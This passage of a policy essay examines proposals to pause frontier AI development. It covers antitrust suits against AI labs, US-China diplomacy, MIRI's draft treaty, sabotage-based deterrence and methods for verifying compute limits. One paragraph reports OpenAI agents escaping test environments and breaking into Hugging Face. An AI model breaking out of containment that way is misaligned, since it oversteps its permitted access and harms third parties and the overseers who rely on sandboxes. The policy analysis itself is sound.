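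On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, which rival executives quickly supported. In the same call, he asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to allow certain conversations about safety. On September 18, four people who paid for the companies' chatbots filed a class action, according to Huamani (2026), *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They argued that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions less valuable.

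Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. They must prove that those statements amounted to an agreement, and several executives praising the same essay is fairly weak evidence of one. Even so, the case gives executives a reason to say less about slowing down. Public deliberation would suffer if they did, because few people know more about what their companies are building.

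The plaintiffs do not object to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption, and US law generally protects businesses that lobby together. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the companies did not need to wait for an exemption to start working on safety. OpenAI was already working on safety problems with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Miller agrees in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. But sharing test results is much easier to justify than agreeing to pause.

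The request for a waiver met resistance in Washington. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want an antitrust exemption and new regulations at the same time. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He worried that regulations would keep new competitors out while an exemption let existing ones cooperate. Trump rejected the calls for regulation, and Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

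The companies continued to seek a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, approaching both Congress and federal regulators, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration called the bid "moat-digging," and Hanley and Rao (2026) also dismissed it as a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey, published in mid-November, opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One pointed out that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that hurt competition. Another preferred guidance because agencies can change it more easily than Congress can change a law. Guidance might make companies comfortable sharing safety research, but it would help less with a pause because a judge in a private lawsuit would not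 have to follow it.

### A law or a court order

Congress could remove most of the antitrust problem by requiring developers to stop when their systems reached certain capabilities, because companies that obeyed the law would not be conspiring with one another. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

A law would also suit deliberation better than the other versions because, as Alaga and Schuett note, it is the only one in which a democratically legitimate body helps decide whether to pause. Legislators could require a public inquiry or a vote, as well as a safety test, before work resumed. But they would have to define terms such as "frontier AI model" in a way that did not quickly go out of date, and companies would lobby to weaken the rules.

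Federal policy was far from this in 2026. Two days before Anthropic's offer, Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary programme in which developers let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The Internet Governance Project objected even to this programme because it gave national security agencies early access to a communication technology. Democrats, who stress the need to regulate AI, won control of Congress in November, but Trump could veto a bill that required a pause.

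A court could order a pause without waiting for Congress. On November 12 four nonprofit groups, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, asked a judge in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. The groups cited cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' admissions that AI might someday destroy humanity (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Other plaintiffs sued AI companies for agreeing to slow down, and the two suits were filed within two months of each other.

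The nonprofits are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop unlawful or unfair business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), their complaint names five practices they consider unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence.

If the groups won, a court order would make all five companies stop at once without an agreement, which would solve both the trust problem among them and the antitrust problem. A judge would decide what counted as a new model and when work could resume, probably after long appeals. All the defendants are American, and the order would not apply to developers in China.

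## What stops states from pausing together

No judge can order the United States and China to stop competing. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute between states only if they consent, and the UN Security Council, which is supposed to enforce its judgments, cannot act over an American or Chinese veto. A state that breaks a treaty therefore faces only however other states choose to respond, whereas a court can make a company pay damages for breaking a contract. States also have armies, so a government that falls behind may fear for its country's independence as well as its income.

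### Power is relative

A company can be satisfied with a healthy profit even if a rival earns more. Governments find this harder, because a rival that grows faster may later use its strength against them. Political scientists call this a concern with relative gains. In *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), Joseph Grieco expressed it as

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*),

where *V* is what a state gets, *W* is what its rival gets, and *k* is how much the state minds the gap.

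This makes a pause much harder to agree on in the game between Alice and Bob. Each gets 10 if both pause. If only one races, the racer gets 12 and the other gets 2, unless a catastrophe leaves both with nothing. Pausing together is still worth 10 to Alice because it leaves no gap between them, but racing alone is now worth 12 + 10*k* to her, before accounting for the risk of catastrophe.

| How much Alice minds the gap (*k*) | Chance of catastrophe above which she would rather pause with Bob |
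|---|---|
| 0 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 41% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 69% |

She also needs to trust Bob more. When the chance of catastrophe was 70 percent and she cared only about her own payoff, 16 percent confidence in him was enough. If *k* is 1, she needs 55 percent.

An unequal pause is even harder to agree on. Suppose it gives Alice 12 and Bob 8. Bob would accept if he cared only about his own payoff, since he gets at most 6 when both race. But if *k* is 1, the pause is worth only 4 to him, and he would rather race unless the chance of catastrophe is at least a third.

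### Who gains if positions freeze

In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang estimates that the United States leads China by six to nine months in the quality of its AI models and by years in compute, where it has roughly seven times China's capacity.

Individual data centres show a similar gap. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest AI sites for the research group Epoch AI. They used the cooling units visible in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside. By their estimate, the site has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a common unit, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee.

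China is unlikely to close this gap soon. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will have 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect export controls to keep Huawei from catching up with Nvidia by 2030.

Who would gain from a pause therefore depends on what it freezes.

| What the pause freezes | Effect on the United States | Effect on China |
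|---|---|---|
| Each side's models where they stand | Keeps its lead of six to nine months | Stays behind |
| All models at a common ceiling | Loses its lead in quality | Can catch up |
| The number of chips | Keeps its lead in compute | Cannot catch up, but cannot fall further behind |
| Training, but not chip production or use | Can run far more copies of its models | Has far fewer AI workers |

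A state that is ahead will prefer the first and last of these, and a state that is behind will prefer the second. China's view of the third depends on what its leaders expect. If they believe Epoch AI's forecasts, they could see a limit on chips as protection against an even larger gap. If they expect Chinese factories to overtake Nvidia eventually, they would see the same limit as making a temporary weakness permanent.

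Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States could slow its research without losing its advantage. He estimates that the country has nine times as much compute as China, and that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. He assumes that research speeds up less than proportionally as compute increases, so the American lab's research is about 1.9 times as fast. The lab could therefore match its rival's speed while using most of its chips for safety, security or customers.

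Parrack's argument is strongest for a slowdown that leaves companies free to use AI. Suppose the United States has nine units of compute and China has one. If China puts half a unit into research and the United States matches it, the United States has 8.5 units left to run AI workers and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. Parrack considers ways the plan could go wrong, including export controls failing and China pooling its chips while American companies keep theirs separate.

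Chinese officials can also see that a slowdown would do little harm to the United States, which could still deploy nine times as much AI. That makes it a bad deal for China, which would probably ask for more chips or a limit on deployment in return. The terms would matter even more in a pause meant for deliberation, because each side's position during the pause would affect how much influence it had over what followed.

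### What the two governments have accepted and refused

President Trump treats the American lead as a reason to keep going. He answered Amodei's call for a slowdown by saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He and his allies dismissed the executives' warnings as overblown or self-serving (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). In line with this position, his June executive order on voluntary testing explicitly bars reading it as permission for mandatory licensing (Koonin, 2026, *Regulating AI Development*).

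China's leader, Xi Jinping, has been more willing to talk about limits. When he visited Washington in September, he said AI must develop under human control, according to Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026). In July 2025, his government published a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which gives the United Nations a central role and promises to help developing countries build and use AI, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. These plans would give more countries a voice in AI policy, but they set no limit on how capable AI may become.

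During the September visit, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November, and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official versions of the agreements. The Chinese version uses the term "AI", while the White House version uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", because Trump dislikes the older term and has tried to rename the technology.

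If an AI system escaped from an American company and attacked a Chinese bank, American officials could use a channel like this to explain that they had not ordered the attack. During a pause, either side could also use it to ask about a suspicious data centre before accusing the other of cheating. But neither government is required to slow down, or even to answer a call. The day after the visit ended, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and should not work with China on the technology. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, as quoted in *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

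Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI. They also discussed superintelligence, but not its definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had also agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement covers more decisions, but "involved" could describe an officer who approves a machine's recommendations without reading them.

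Just before Trump and Xi met, the United States tightened its restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to China, according to BigGo Finance. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the disputes the leaders left open.

Trump has refused both a slowdown and cooperation with China on AI. In Shenzhen he also opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Calling for coordination is easier for a country that is behind, and the summit announcements don't commit China to slowing its own laboratories. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, written for the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) judge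 that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential training processes or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

The two countries have paused their trade war, and in Shenzhen they agreed to extend the truce, which was due to expire in January. A trade truce is much easier to keep than a pause in AI development would be, because each side sees at once if the other raises tariffs and can raise its own the next day. A country that discovered secret AI training might need months or years to catch up.

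### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues think rapid progress toward an agreement may become possible only after a disaster. The United States has no incentive to bind its industry by treaty because it can regulate at home if it chooses, and smaller countries fear losing access to the technology. A crisis, such as a financial collapse caused by AI or the loss of control over an AI system, could make inaction worse than agreement. It would also force governments to decide quickly and make it harder for any one of them to block a deal.

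They point to the Chernobyl disaster, which led to international rules on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to stricter rules for banks. They acknowledge that crises have not reliably produced good governance, and cite the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning. They therefore want governments to draft treaties in advance, agree on which risks are unacceptable, and build the technical means to shut systems down.

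In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Parrack reports that the company has since notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. Executives called for a slowdown, and the two governments agreed on a hotline, but Trump still refused to slow down. A worse incident might have changed his mind, but it could also make rivals race harder, particularly if one blamed the other. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, a frightened United States expanded its space and missile programmes.

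Governments have sometimes agreed on limits before a disaster happened. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit and national claims to the Moon two years before anyone landed there. Fear may well have helped, since the Cuban missile crisis was only five years earlier, but the negotiators did not wait for a disaster in space. Waiting is a poor strategy if the first disaster could be the loss of control over a superintelligence, because there might be no government left to learn from it.

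A crisis is also a bad time to deliberate about values. Wilkinson and colleagues expect short deadlines and weaker vetoes to break the deadlock, but these conditions also give fewer people a chance to object. A treaty drafted beforehand could reduce this problem by reserving time for public discussion after the emergency measures take effect.

### Koonin's case against a broad treaty

Steven Koonin, a physicist and former US energy official now at the Hoover Institution, doubts that even a well-prepared treaty would last. His first reason is that inspectors would have little to inspect, because dangerous training looks like weather forecasting from the outside and a bedroom can serve as a laboratory. This is a fair point about small models, but much less so about frontier models. Cottier and Bye could identify Horinger's cooling equipment in satellite images and even see signs that the fans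 were turning. But they could not see what the chips were computing, which is harder for anyone checking a pause to determine.

Koonin's second reason is national interest. He argues that states keep agreements when doing so requires little sacrifice and break them otherwise, as many did with their promises to cut greenhouse gases. AI brings military power as well as wealth, so he expects the temptation to cheat to grow as the technology improves. He also thinks open democracies would comply, while authoritarian states could choose whether to.

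The distrust is mutual, however. The United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018 while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Chinese leaders could reasonably ask whether the United States would stay in a pause agreement after its next election.

Climate change is also an imperfect comparison, because a country that burns more coal keeps the benefit and shares the harm with everyone else, while a country that loses control of a superintelligence would be among the first harmed. A government that fears this outcome has a selfish reason to hold back. In Grieco's terms, that reason can outweigh concern about relative gains, but only if the danger is high.

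Koonin's own example of nuclear weapons partly supports a pause. He writes that nonproliferation slowed their spread but did not prevent it. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. A pause would succeed if it delayed dangerous AI for as long as people needed, even if it could not prevent it.

Koonin's third reason is that AI is useful. A government that gave up nuclear weapons did not have to tell its citizens to forgo benefits such as better cancer tests. He expects doctors, farmers and software developers to oppose long restrictions. This objection is weaker at the start of a pause on new frontier systems, because people could keep the tools they have. But they would miss more improvements with each further year, so the objection is serious for the long pauses that deliberation might require.

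Koonin would accept narrow agreements on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, AI-designed biological or chemical weapons, and AI attacks on nuclear command systems, all of which cause severe harm and have few peaceful uses. Such agreements might keep rivals alive long enough to deliberate, but companies and states would still compete over almost everything else. Koonin notes that Niall Ferguson, a historian at the same institution, draws the opposite lesson from the nuclear age and wants a rapid US–Chinese détente built on AI arms control.

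### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed agreement

The most detailed plan for a broad treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California group that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes how the United States and China could lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades.

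The two countries would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement. Other powerful states could join later, but Scher and colleagues want to keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly. The rules depend on the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a system:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² | No approval needed |
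| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The ceiling is below the scale of many existing models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the ceiling would allow. The prohibition would apply to new training, so people could keep using existing AI.

Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Assuming 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip, 16 chips would take about 18 days to reach the lower threshold and five years to reach the upper one. Anyone hiding one small cluster would therefore struggle to train a prohibited model.

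Limits on chips would not be enough if researchers found ways to do more with each one. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given result every year, then after five years a model trained with the most computation allowed would be as capable as one that would have needed 32 times as much at the start. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to check. Coalition members would look for violations partly through interviews and whistleblowers.

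The coalition would need nearly every country to take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both paused without involving anyone else, the next competitor might need a couple of years. They expect most countries to join once they understand the danger. For the rest, the coalition could apply increasing pressure:

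1. It could offer security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.
2. It could cut off supplies of AI chips and the equipment for making them.
3. It could impose economic sanctions and visa bans.
4. If these failed, it could disrupt the development of superintelligence directly.

States would most likely never sign the agreement. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist and that the United States would give up its technological lead, which Trump has said he wants to keep. China would have to let in inspectors, who would initially need continuous physical access to chips. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that checks could leak sensitive information, and China is especially unwilling to let outsiders see its model weights and training processes.

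If the two did sign, the limits on research seem likely to be the weakest part of the agreement. Inspectors can count chips, but ideas are harder to detect. Scher and colleagues warn that new methods or the spread of hardware could make their plan less effective, and that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. They chose low thresholds partly for this reason.

Their main purpose is to prevent loss of control, but they cite a 2025 public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". A treaty that enforced the second condition could give people decades to discuss what they want from the technology. It would need a way to find out what the public thinks, in China as well as the United States.

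### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google head Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed that rival states could restrain one another without a treaty. Under what they call "mutual assured AI malfunction", a state that saw a rival trying to build an AI system capable of dominating everyone else would sabotage the project. It might start by spying, then secretly corrupt the system's training, attack the data centre's power or cooling with computer viruses, and finally bomb the data centre. Each state would know this, so none would expect to gain much by racing for dominance.

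Nuclear deterrence inspired the idea. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, which everyone would notice, but a saboteur has to act before a rival succeeds, using intelligence that may be wrong. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND doubted that states could judge a rival's progress well enough or rely on attacks to stop it. David Abecassis, who later helped write MIRI's agreement, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence needs a clear line that states can see a rival crossing in time to act.

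A government that is unsure how much progress would provoke an attack may stop well before that point. But uncertainty also gives states a reason to hide their work, scatter their chips and protect their data centres, which makes sabotage harder and increases suspicion. The leading state has more to lose from such a contest, since a single successful attack on Colossus 2 would destroy about 14 times as much compute as one on Horinger.

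Even if deterrence worked, it would do little to help people deliberate. Rivals would have a reason to advance as close as they dared to the point that would provoke sabotage, and they could still compete in every other way. Governments that expected sabotage would also be less willing to tell their own citizens what they were building.

### When enforcement becomes the danger

MIRI's agreement shares part of this problem, because its last resort is to disrupt the work of a state that refuses to stop. The coalition might stop a small country with sanctions or a computer virus, but attacking a nuclear power's data centre could start the kind of war that a pause is supposed to make less likely. If each confrontation had a 2 percent chance of leading to war, the chance that at least one in ten confrontations would do so is about 18 percent.

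Attacks can also encourage what they are meant to prevent. In 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist, found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack pushed Iraq's leaders into a secret and much more determined effort to build nuclear weapons. A state enforcing an AI pause could more easily attack by mistake, since the same building can house a weather model or a forbidden one. Requiring an inspection before any attack, and a chance for the accused state to explain itself, would reduce this danger but would also give a cheating state more time to finish its forbidden model.

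Effective enforcement creates a different risk, because whoever controls the chips can use them. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan opens some routes to authoritarian rule, though they think the present race opens more. A government could silence critics by using its powers to monitor researchers, or by describing a political opponent's work as prohibited research. Hanson's fear of a world government could also apply to the two leading governments acting together. They could keep extending the pause because it suited them, while using existing AI to watch their citizens and influence their beliefs.

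Roughly four-fifths of the world's people live outside the United States and China and would have no government on the council at first. Adding members would give more of them a say in when the pause ended and what it was for. But each new member with a veto could block changes to the rules. The rules would have to change whenever researchers found a way to train more capable systems with fewer chips.

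## How a pause could be checked

An inspector checking a pause on frontier AI would have to establish where the chips are, how they are being used, and whether anyone has a large undeclared store of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the second task into three parts. Inspectors must confirm that each AI model came from the training its owner described, that it has the properties the agreement requires, and that no known data centre is being used for undeclared work. The paper's methods are designed for uses of thousands of chips over several months, so most universities and small firms could carry on without inspections.

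### Two weapons treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union helped draft the convention, but soon after signing, it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian drug and vaccine institutes that secretly worked on weapons and eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

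In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and some American scientists believed them. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

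Without inspections, the Soviet side misjudged the Americans too. The United States had given up biological weapons in 1969, but Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, recalls in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had assumed the Americans were cheating as well. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured American sites and found no weapons programme. Negotiators later spent years drafting an inspection system for the convention. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories.

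New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, did have inspectors. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads. The two governments exchanged lists of their missiles and bombers, each with its own identifying number, and each government could inspect the other up to 18 times a year. At a missile base, the inspectors chose a missile, and the hosts opened its nose so that the inspectors could count the warheads. The hosts could first cover the warheads to hide their design.

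The two countries carried out 328 inspections and sent each other more than 25,000 notices about their forces. The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its part in the treaty in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Checking the limit depended on both governments letting inspectors in, which they did for nine years.

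Inspectors can learn more about compliance by counting warheads than by counting chips. A warhead has one use, but a chip looks the same whether it is doing permitted or forbidden work, as does a vaccine factory.

### One data centre, from declaration to challenge

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) sketches an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. A pause would forbid those runs, but inspectors would need much the same procedure. For example, the owner of a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips might be allowed to use them to serve customers but not to train new models.

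The owner would first send a declaration to a technical secretariat run by both governments, giving the building's location, the serial number of every chip, the power supply, and the planned work. The secretariat would compare the declaration with the chip maker's sales records. If the maker had shipped 100,000 chips to this owner and the declaration listed 97,000, someone would have to account for the other 3,000.

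Inspectors would then visit, count the chips, and install cameras to make sure nobody removed any. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think countries could do this immediately, since it requires access but no new technology.

They call the next step compute accounting. The owner of the chips records how it used them, and inspectors test whether the record is true. The inspectors then check whether the unexplained hours would be enough for a forbidden training run. In 30 days, 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, nearly all of that month's total. If inspectors could account for 99 percent of the hours, the remaining 1 percent each month would take about eight years to add up to such a run.

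If the power meters then showed the building using much more electricity than its declared work should need, the secretariat would ask for an explanation and, if unsatisfied, for a challenge inspection. Under managed access, inspectors would see enough to answer a particular question while the owner concealed unrelated secrets. They might find an innocent cause, such as a faulty cooling system. If the owner refused to let them in, the parties could presume a violation, which Baker and colleagues note is the practice in nuclear nonproliferation. Daley wants governments to agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what happens after one. In the game between Alice and Bob, a one-in-three chance of detection could deter cheating, but only if detection came early enough for the other side to respond.

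None of this would reveal a second data centre that the owner had not declared. Scher and Thiergart would look for one by tracing chips rather than searching for buildings, because few companies make advanced chips and many small sites can increasingly work together as one. But the chip records would have to be very good. If factories had made 10 million chips before the pause and inspectors could not find 1 percent of them, the missing 100,000 chips could fill another data centre of the same size.

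### The methods and how ready they are

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checking. Three rely on equipment: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data travelling between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. The table combines these layers with methods that Scher and Thiergart assess.

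| Method | What it can show | How ready it is | Time to build | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits, counts and cameras | Where declared chips are | Ready | None, given access | Size and layout of the site |
| Location signals from chips | Roughly where each chip is | Needs chips that better resist tampering | Years | Possibly only a general location |
| Security features in chips | What each chip has been running | Some versions are common, but not secure enough against states | Years, and perhaps new chips | Models and code, if the security fails |
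| Network taps | Whether traffic between chips fits the declared work | Pilot projects | Under two years for one version | Models and data, unless the device keeps them confidential |
| Power sensors and reruns | Whether declared work explains all the chips' activity | Technical problems remain | Years | Little from power readings; code and data from reruns |
| Slow outside connections | That a group of chips cannot usefully join a large training run | Needs minor changes to existing technology | Probably short | Layout of the site, but no code |
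| Tests on sealed models | Whether a model has the agreed properties | Basic versions are close, but not secure enough against states | Years for a strong version | Little, if the seal holds |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Potentially any violation | Ready | Little | Anything the staff know |
| Intelligence agencies | Potentially any violation | In use | None | Anything the agencies can find |

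Location signals work because nothing travels faster than light. If a chip answers a message from a server within a thousandth of a second, it must be less than 150 kilometres away. The chip proves its identity with a secret key, so the method works only if the key stays secret.

A network tap can be part of a device that sits beside the AI chip and compares the chip's activity with what the owner declared. In one family of designs, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, the casing would destroy the chip if it detected tampering. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Installing it in every large data centre would take longer.

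In a rerun, inspectors repeat some of the declared work on another computer and see whether they get the same result. They don't need to repeat much of it. If 5 percent of the entries in a record were false, 50 reruns chosen at random would have a 92 percent chance of finding at least one false entry. But both countries would have to trust the computer that did the reruns with secret code and data, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

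They are more hopeful about limiting how fast data can move in and out of a group of chips. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions send out little more than text. Engineers could give 128 chips fast links to one another but only a slow connection to anything outside the group. The chips could then serve the public efficiently but would be of little use in a larger training run, and inspectors would never have to see any code. This would suit a pause for deliberation, because people could keep using existing AI to help them think.

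Whistleblower programmes need little technology, and Pasechnik's defection shows how much one person can reveal. But he defected some 16 years after Biopreparat began, and Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well such programmes work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. People in an authoritarian country may also risk far more by speaking out.

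Several imperfect methods can together make cheating risky. If three independent methods each had a 40 percent chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one would catch it is 78 percent. That chance would be lower if one mistake, such as a missing entry in the chip records, weakened all three.

Better tools would also make a pause less disruptive. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a non-specialist's review, predicts that a treaty signed today would probably require countries to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. It is much easier to confirm that a data centre is switched off than to work out what its chips are doing. The new tools would let data centres reopen for permitted work.

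### What the checks give away

Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but inspectors might also spy. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, rather than technical calculations. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections, and both countries went on testing underground for decades.

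AI companies already face this problem in their own country. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, had unusually good access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

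The reason is plausible, and METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had made the cuts. But readers have to trust METR's judgement on evidence they cannot see, and METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Chinese officials would be unlikely to accept on this basis that an American company was behaving well. The public also loses information it needs to deliberate about how fast AI should advance.

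Better technology may not remove the conflict between inspection and secrecy. Daley argues that AI will help inspectors spot violations in ordinary records, but also infer secrets from them. Governments might then disclose less, which would leave more doubt and give opponents of the agreement a reason to demand more access. Methods that reveal only a yes or no answer could break this cycle, but both sides would first have to trust the equipment that produces it.

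Baker and colleagues also worry about abuse, since a device that can shut down a rival's forbidden training could shut down its hospitals' AI systems too. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

### Why limits on training size are weakening

Governments and researchers have usually tried to limit AI through compute because chips are physical objects from a narrow supply chain. They often base the limit on the number of operations used to train a model. California's AI safety law, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

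A check that looks only for training runs above 10²⁶ operations could miss models that advance the frontier. In December 2026 Anthropic revealed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer operations than that (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). He said that many recent gains in capability came from better algorithms, not just more compute. He added that AI systems are doing more of the research on algorithms, so capabilities could improve faster even if training runs do not grow much.

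Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ operations for large developers. McCandlish believes this would affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because he thinks the company trains models more efficiently. A lower threshold would cover more models but also make inspectors' work harder. The table assumes the same chip speed as before, the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, and the imaginary data centre with 100,000 chips.

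| Limit on training | H100s needed to reach it in six months | Price of those chips | Time to reach it with 1 percent of the data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | 16,000 | $500 million | 8 years |
| 10²⁵ operations | 1,600 | $50 million | 10 months |
| 10²⁴ operations | 160 | $5 million | 1 month |

Each time the limit on training compute falls by a factor of ten, inspectors have to watch clusters a tenth as large and can tolerate a tenth as much unexplained activity. At 10²⁴ operations, the ceiling in MIRI's proposed agreement, they would have to watch clusters as small as 160 chips. Such clusters are far smaller than those Baker and colleagues considered, and many more organisations could afford one.

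A commenter on the forum LessWrong argued in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) that Anthropic's disclosure was bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on checking compute. One of them, Plan A, would let researchers publish better algorithms because it assumes inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to use them. The commenter thought unmonitored clusters might already be dangerous or soon become so. Vladimir Nesov replied that the disclosure covered only most of Anthropic's 2026 models, so the most capable ones could still have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

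Nesov's point makes the news less dramatic, but a fixed limit on training size still allows more capable models every time someone finds a better method. Limiting the total number of chips would work better, since researchers also need compute to find those methods, and McCandlish still considers compute an important foundation of AI research. A chip limit would slow the growth of capabilities but could not stop it.

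### What might replace them

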